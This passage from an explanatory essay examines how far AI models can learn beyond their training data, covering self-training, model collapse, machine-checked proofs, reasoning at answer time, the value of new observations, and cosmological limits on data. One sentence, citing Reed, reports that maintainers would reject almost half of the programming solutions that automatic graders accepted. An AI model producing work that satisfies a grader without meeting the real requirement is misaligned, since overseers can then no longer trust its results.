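D_c is the amount of contingent information, such as the words of English or the facts of history, and D_u is the amount of universal structure, such as repetition and nesting. Self-play increases D_u without limit but leaves D_c unchanged, so part of the loss remains. The paper concludes that facts about a particular world must come from interacting with it. This is close to the argument we started with, but it also implies computation could supply part of what models now get from text.

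It is still unclear how large that part is. The networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, and in Stern and colleagues' experiments, artificial data no longer helped once a model had a billion tokens of text.

### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics is the most impressive example of generating data by computation. A model proposes proofs, a program checks every step, and the model trains on the proofs that pass. Li, Sun and Deng list several successes with this method, including a silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which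 a computer checks each step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct the day after its release.

Settling the question required no new measurements of the world because the axioms already implied the answer, though nobody had found a proof in more than 160 years. Claude had learned from centuries of human mathematics, which made the search much shorter. In principle, a large enough search could have found the proof without any of it.

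Li, Sun and Deng explain such successes differently, treating the checker as an outside source of information, like an experiment. That description fits a test that runs software on a real machine. But a proof checker would give no information to an ideal learner that knew the rules of logic, because those rules determine every verdict. The checker helps real models because their computation is limited, which is the situation epiplexity describes.

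### Training on a model's own output

Self-training tends to fail without a checker or new data. If Z_t is the model after t rounds of learning from its own output, the data-processing inequality gives I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t), so each round can at best preserve the model's information about X. In practice, some is lost. A pattern that occurs once in 1,000 examples has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, and a model trained only on that sample may never produce it again. This gradual decline is called model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that it typically appears within a few generations if too little new real data enters the training set.

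Li, Sun and Deng saw something similar in a model that judged whether answers met a user's requirements. They repeatedly trained it on its own earlier judgments while keeping the answers the same. It became stricter every time and ended up rejecting nearly every answer, although each round of criticism looked plausible.

Collapse is avoidable even when nobody can tell real data from generated data. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, proved this for a simple learner that estimates the average and spread of a bell-shaped distribution. Each round adds a new batch to all the earlier data. If α_t is the generated share of batch t, n_t is its size and N_{t+1} is the total after adding it, the estimates converge on the truth exactly when

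Σ (1 − α_t) · n_t / N_{t+1} = ∞

With equal batches, n_t / N_{t+1} shrinks roughly like 1/t. If 1 percent of every batch is real, the sum behaves like 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...), which grows without limit, so even this small share is enough. If the real share also shrinks like 1/t, the sum stays finite and some error remains forever. However, as long as the original real data stay in the pool, the expected squared error of the average never exceeds twice its starting value.

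Convergence can be very slow. Halving the squared error of the average takes about twice as much data when less than half of each batch is generated, but about 32 times as much when 90 percent is generated. A learner that could recognize and discard the generated examples would again need only twice as much, so filtering out generated text would still be valuable. Large generative models are much more complicated than this learner, but Turgeman and Tirer found a similar pattern when they repeatedly trained an image generator on mixtures of real and generated pictures.

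### Reasoning at answer time

Many current models also work through a long series of computational steps before they answer. This can reveal anything that the question and the model's training already imply, which may be a great deal. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives the example of finding the shortest route through a list of cities. The map contains everything needed for the answer, but 20 cities allow about 60 million billion different round trips. Better algorithms avoid trying them all, but they still need computation to find the shortest.

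Extra attempts help most when the model can check the results. If a model has a 1 percent chance of finding a valid proof on each independent attempt, 300 attempts give it a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, and a proof checker can pick it out. A model can also make 300 guesses at the serial number, but it can't tell whether any of them is right. A lock that opens only for the correct number would let it check, but each try at the lock would be a new observation.

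Reasoning could also make performance fall less steeply with distance from the training data, because a model that derives an answer from familiar rules doesn't need a similar example. But no amount of reasoning will let it derive a village's population if nothing in its training data or prompt bears on that number.

### How little data might be enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that people greatly underestimate how much a small amount of data can reveal. In the story, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that encodes a picture of about 4 million bits. Humans, who have an average IQ of 140, spend ten years on each picture, and by the third they have worked out much of the physics of another universe. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have at least considered general relativity as a possible explanation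 by the third frame.

He accepts that there is a theoretical limit. One bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit unrelated to a question reveals nothing about it. But he thinks human scientists come nowhere near this limit. A single uncompressed webcam frame contains about 7 million bits, far more than are needed to write down the known laws of physics.

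The computational physicist titotal (2023) replied that most of those bits have nothing to do with gravity. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force billions of times weaker than that of a gentle breeze. In the video, they fall side by side and don't visibly move towards each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. The fall could come from an accelerating spaceship, or from some force that the ground exerts on everything. The observer would have to assume a gigantic mass out of view to prefer Newton's explanation. titotal illustrated the argument with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made by software with no law of gravity in it.

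Solomonoff's method makes this objection precise. After seeing some data, the odds between two theories are

(starting weight of A / starting weight of B) × (probability of the data under A / probability of the data under B)

Suppose general relativity takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a simple rule that things accelerate downwards, and both predict the video equally well. The second ratio is then 1, so the odds against general relativity stay at 2^1000 to 1 however many frames are seen. Only an observation that the two theories predict differently can change those odds. One example is the bending of starlight by the sun, which astronomers measured during an eclipse at about a two-thousandth of a degree.

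Yudkowsky could answer that the superintelligence has to explain the whole scene, including why apples and grass exist, and that real physics may be the shortest explanation of it all. That is possible, but titotal's computer graphics show that much simpler rules can also produce such images. Yudkowsky's weaker claim, that the superintelligence would invent general relativity as one hypothesis among many, is easier to defend. A learner can generate theories by computation alone, but it needs relevant observations to give any of them much credence.

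*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* adds that a mind starting from nothing would need a long series of steps to reach even the conclusions its data support. Real learners shorten the process by reusing what they already know. A current AI system could connect the apple with general relativity immediately, but only because it has read physics books containing the results of centuries of experiments.

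Still, people have sometimes greatly overestimated how much data a task requires. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions an estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10^30 years of records. Current AI models rival physics-based forecasts after training on about 40 years. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute much of this accuracy to training on coarse data, which lets the models learn how small disturbances affect large weather patterns without reproducing the rapid growth of small errors. When they ran official versions of one model, its useful forecasts lasted 9.3 days with 24-hour time steps and 2.0 days with 1-hour steps.

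### Getting new observations

A system can also go beyond the limit of its dataset by adding to it. If S is a new observation, the inequality becomes

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

The last term is the information that S adds to the old data. Looking up the serial number in a factory database supplies all 20 bits at once. Web search, experiments and learning during use also add information this way. When an input is far from the training data, a retrieved document can supply the missing fact or an example close to the input, without changing the model's parameters.

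Computation can make new observations much more informative by choosing them well. Finding the serial number takes about half a million guesses on average if the only answers are "right" and "wrong", but only 20 questions, one for each bit, if any yes-or-no question is allowed. Experiments have a similar advantage over passive observation. Watching more apples fall would not have revealed the attraction between metal balls, which Henry Cavendish measured in the eighteenth century with a delicate balance, a 160-kilogram ball and an enclosure that kept out the wind.

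If new observations are necessary, progress may depend on how quickly AI systems can get them. Tom Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research inside data centers will not quickly produce systems that are superhuman at everything. Models improve at what they can practise, he writes, and for most jobs the internet contains descriptions of the work but no record of someone doing it. Programming is the main exception, because the code is the work. Better learning algorithms don't help with a job if the relevant data don't exist.

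Reed also doubts that simulation can fill the gap. Whether a product succeeds depends on what millions of people prefer, and nobody can read those preferences from existing data because many appear only when people face a real choice. A model trained on a substitute may get better only at the substitute. Reed notes that human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on one well-known programming test. He therefore expects progress outside programming to depend on using AI widely in the real economy.

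This is plausible for tasks where the missing information is new, such as how voters will react to a candidate or patients to a drug. It is less plausible where old data contain indirect evidence, as past elections and drug trials do about future ones. Systems may also become better at learning from little feedback. In the ARC-AGI-3 results that ARC Prize published after Reed's essay, GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median human tester on nearly all levels. But those games respond instantly and cost almost nothing to play. A better model can choose a more promising drug and design a more informative trial, but if the trial has to follow patients for five years, the result will still take five years.

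## The finite accessible universe as a limit on data

There is an argument that the shortage of data is permanent, even if a civilization could keep running five-year trials and making other observations for billions of years. Only a finite part of the universe can ever send us information, and the number of possible situations is far larger than the number of observations anyone could make. Some situations would therefore always lie far from any learner's data. No single source seems to make this whole argument, and the version here combines results from cosmology, the physics of computation and learning theory.

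### Light cones and the event horizon

No signal travels faster than light. If a star 100 light years away exploded 50 years ago, nobody on Earth can know about it for another 50 years. The past light cone of a given place and time is the set of events that could have sent a signal there, and its future light cone is the set of events that a signal from there could reach. If space did not expand, an observer's past light cone would eventually include any place, however distant.

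Space is expanding, and in the standard cosmological model the expansion is accelerating. The philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that the distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years. Light that leaves Earth now will never reach a galaxy more than 16.5 billion light years away, because the space in between expands too fast. By symmetry, we will never see anything that is happening now beyond that distance, which cosmologists call the event horizon.

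Light that set out earlier can reach us from further away. Ord distinguishes four regions, with distances measured as they are today.

| Region | Radius in billions of light years | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Affectable universe | 16.5 | Places that light leaving Earth now can eventually reach |
| Observable universe | 46.4 | Places whose early light could have reached us by now |
| Eventually observable universe | 62.9 | Places whose early light will reach Earth if we wait forever |
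| Ultimately observable universe | 79.4 | Places that some traveller leaving Earth now could eventually see |

We may see only part of a distant galaxy's history. In a galaxy halfway to the edge of the eventually observable universe, we will only ever see what happened in the first 4.1 billion years after the Big Bang. In about 150 billion years, our small group of galaxies will no longer be able to exchange signals with any other group. Old light from outside will keep arriving, but expansion will stretch it until no instrument can detect it.

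The horizon limits where data can come from, but it does not stop a learner from observing its own galaxy indefinitely. The argument also needs a limit on energy to show that the total amount of data is finite.

### How many bits the universe allows

The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), estimated how much computation all the matter in the observable universe could have performed since the Big Bang. Quantum mechanics limits a system with energy E to at most

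2E/πħ operations per second

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Lloyd applied this to the energy of all the matter within the observable universe and multiplied by the universe's age, which gives about 10^120 operations.

The number of bits a system can store depends on how many distinct states it can be in. Lloyd found the maximum for the observable universe by imagining that all its matter had turned into radiation, and arrived at about 10^90 bits. If gravity can store information too, the figure rises to about 10^120, but this is less certain because physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity. Both figures are rough upper limits, and reaching them would require using every particle in the observable universe as part of a computer.

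In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman calculated a limit for the future instead. They imagined machines spreading out from Earth at nearly the speed of light, turning all the matter they meet into radiation and sending it back. The machines can go only halfway to the horizon, because radiation sent from farther away would never reach Earth. They can therefore collect matter from only an eighth of the volume within the horizon, and the expansion of the universe weakens the returning radiation so much that only an eighth of its energy arrives. The total energy received is about 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

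Processing a bit also has a minimum energy cost, which is lower at lower temperatures. An accelerating universe never cools completely, because the horizon itself gives off faint radiation. At that final temperature, the cost is about 2.6 × 10^−53 joules per bit, so the number of bits that an observer can ever process is at most

3.5 × 10^67 / 2.6 × 10^−53 ≈ 1.35 × 10^120

Krauss and Starkman assumed that the expansion is already purely exponential, and a first correction for this roughly doubles the energy. They also considered computing where the energy is, but the distant computers would have to report back before they lost contact, and this approach would process only about a sixth as many bits.

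The result covers observations too, since a learner has to process whatever it learns from. It describes the future, but is close to Lloyd's figure of 10^120 for the past.

### If the expansion does not keep accelerating

These limits depend on dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration. Cosmologists describe it by w, its pressure divided by its energy density. In the standard model, w is always −1. Ord notes that if w stayed between −1 and −1/3, the number of galaxies within reach would still be finite. If it stayed above −1/3, the expansion would slow and light could eventually reach galaxies at any distance.

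Lea reports in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026) that the evidence for acceleration recently survived a challenge. But dark energy may be changing. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) combines two large galaxy surveys and estimates that w is about −0.84 today and rising. If w kept rising along the fitted line, it would pass −1/3 when the universe had roughly doubled in size. However, the estimated trend is less than two standard errors from zero, and the line describes only the past.

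The expansion could even reverse. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fitted a simple model of dark energy to recent data and found a 93.8 percent probability that the universe will eventually collapse. That figure depends on the model and its starting assumptions, and Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls a collapse a remote possibility. The limit would still be finite in a collapsing universe, because time would run out, and Lloyd found that only a finite amount of computation could take place before then. The limit is least certain if the expansion slows down but never stops. Ord suspects that a civilization's resources might be finite even in that case, but he does not rule out unlimited computation.

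### The number of possible texts

Suppose that the limit is real, and compare it with the number of inputs that a language model might receive. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different texts of 1,000 tokens is

50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4,699

Suppose a learner had to store a separate yes-or-no answer for every text. With 10^120 bits, it could cover all texts of 25 tokens, about one sentence, but not all texts of 26. With 10^90 bits, it could cover all texts of only 19 tokens. Even if the physical estimates were too low by a factor of a trillion trillion, these limits would rise by only about five tokens, so the learner could not store answers for all texts of 1,000 tokens.

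Most of these texts are gibberish, so a better count would include only those a person might plausibly write. If each token has the equivalent of ten equally likely continuations (a perplexity of 10), there are about 10^1,000 plausible texts of this length, which is still far too many to store.

But only a tiny share of the plausible texts will ever exist. If ten billion people each wrote a new one every minute for a billion years, they would produce about 5 × 10^24 texts. Storing them all would take about 10^29 bits, far fewer than Lloyd's 10^90. So a learner would have room for every text it would ever encounter, if those texts could be identified in advance.

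The same is true of situations in general. If the accessible universe can go through only finitely many distinguishable states, only finitely many situations can arise in it. The argument compares a finite number of observations with all possible situations, when it should compare them with the situations that will occur.

### Small samples and large spaces

A learner needs a separate entry for each text only if the answers are unrelated, as in the no-free-lunch examples. If the learner has found the rule behind the answers, a small sample can be enough for a vast number of inputs. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) proves this for learners that choose each step using only the symbol in front of them and a finite set of internal states and records. Every task has a threshold input size. If such a learner is correct on all inputs up to that size, it will be correct on every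 input its memory can hold.

The reason is that such a learner can encounter only finitely many local situations, and small inputs produce all of them. For adding binary numbers, inputs up to length 9 are enough. There are about 10^602,060 pairs of million-digit binary numbers, far more than the number of possible texts, yet this learner could add any pair that fitted in its memory.

The guarantee fails if the learner's behaviour also depends on something that keeps taking new values, such as a symbol's position in the input. Two learners can then agree on every input up to some length and disagree beyond it, so examples up to that length cannot distinguish them. According to the paper, a large network could be either kind of learner. A model trained on short sums might have learned addition, or it might have learned a rule that stops working at the eleventh digit.

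Many problems have no exact rule to find, but similar inputs have similar answers. The distance to the nearest example then matters more than the number of possible inputs. As a fraction of the whole range, that distance is typically about D^(−1/d) for D examples in d dimensions. If the inputs vary in ten dimensions, a trillion examples reduce it to 0.06, and 10^120 examples would reduce it to a trillionth. In a thousand dimensions, the distances are 0.97 and 0.76, so even the largest dataset that physics allows would barely help. Whether some inputs must always be far from the data therefore depends mostly on how many ways inputs can really vary, and much less on the size of the universe.

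The no-free-lunch theorems don't depend on the size of the universe either. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) discusses a related argument that, for any learning machine, someone could build another that learns everything the first can and one more regularity. This rules out a perfect general-purpose learner, but the extra regularity that a given machine can't learn may be one that nobody ever encounters.

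### A learner inside the universe

The counting argument fails unless we add the premise that the learner is part of the universe. The learner therefore can't store the whole universe, see beyond its own horizon or observe the future. Some of these restrictions matter much more than others.

Storage is limited in principle, but the limit is unlikely to matter in practice. A learner that used half of all the available bits could record at most the current state of the other half, with no room left for the past. But a learner rarely needs a complete record. For example, it can predict whether a bridge will hold without knowing the position of every atom in it.

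The horizon's limit on data matters less because the horizon also limits the situations a learner can face. Events beyond it can never affect Earth, so a learner here will never face a problem that depends on them. A copy of the learner sent to a distant galaxy might meet things that nobody on Earth will ever see, but it could also collect data there.

Even without a horizon, observation would leave some questions open. *The Universe Is Unknowable From Within It* (Manchak, 2025) describes a theorem in general relativity. Except for certain exotic universes that allow time travel, for any possible universe there is a different one in which every observer could see exactly the same things. The proof joins infinitely many copies of the original universe through wormholes, placing each wormhole where the relevant observers can't see it. Such constructions are usually unrealistic, and the theorem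 concerns the shape of the universe as a whole, so it has little bearing on the tasks people give AI systems.

The inability to observe the future matters most. David Wolpert, known for the no-free-lunch theorems, also proved a limit on prediction. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) considers any device that answers yes-or-no questions about the universe it belongs to. Suppose an engineer wires a lamp to light up exactly when the device answers "no", and someone asks the device whether the lamp will be lit. Either answer will be wrong.

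Two devices can't be perfect predictors of each other either, if people can set them up independently. If they could, someone could set the first to give the same answer as the second and the second to give the opposite answer to the first, which is a contradiction. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, points out that these results would hold even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum effects, and for devices more powerful than any ordinary computer. So Pierre-Simon Laplace's claim that complete knowledge of the present would allow perfect prediction of the future is wrong in this limited sense.

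However, the theorem guarantees only that each device will get some question wrong. A second device that had no influence on the lamp could easily predict the lamp's behavior. The failure also does not depend on distance from the training data, because the first device would still be wrong after training on data from a billion similar lamps.

Ignorance of the future is a better reason to expect gaps in a learner's data. Existing data don't determine everything that will happen tomorrow, and the learner may have to act before it can observe the outcome. This would also be true in an infinite universe, because a learner would still have made only finitely many observations at any given moment. The finite limit adds only that new observations will eventually run out.

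### How far away the limit is

A training set of 100 trillion tokens, within the range Patel gives for leading models, takes up at most about 10^15 bits. Lloyd's lower estimate is 10^90 bits, 75 orders of magnitude larger. If training data doubled every year, they would reach that estimate in about 250 years. At 3 percent a year, the estimated growth rate of web text, they would take about 5,800 years.

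Extra data may become less useful long before then. Stone (2025), in *Why bigger training sets must yield diminishing returns*, starts from the idea that the information in a training set limits the performance of any system trained on it. He argues that adding one item to a set of n provides at most

½ · log₂((n + 1)/n)

bits of new information. By this formula, doubling a training set of any size adds at most half a bit. That is about what we would expect when repeated noisy measurements refine an estimate of a single number, because doubling the measurements makes the estimate about 1.4 times as precise. As a limit on all AI systems, it seems too strict to me. A new random serial number of 20 bits adds all 20, however many items came before it.

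The physical limit therefore does not affect how steeply performance falls in today's models. The co-folding models do badly on unfamiliar ligands because their training archive contains few similar structures and they have not learned enough of the underlying chemistry to predict accurately without them.
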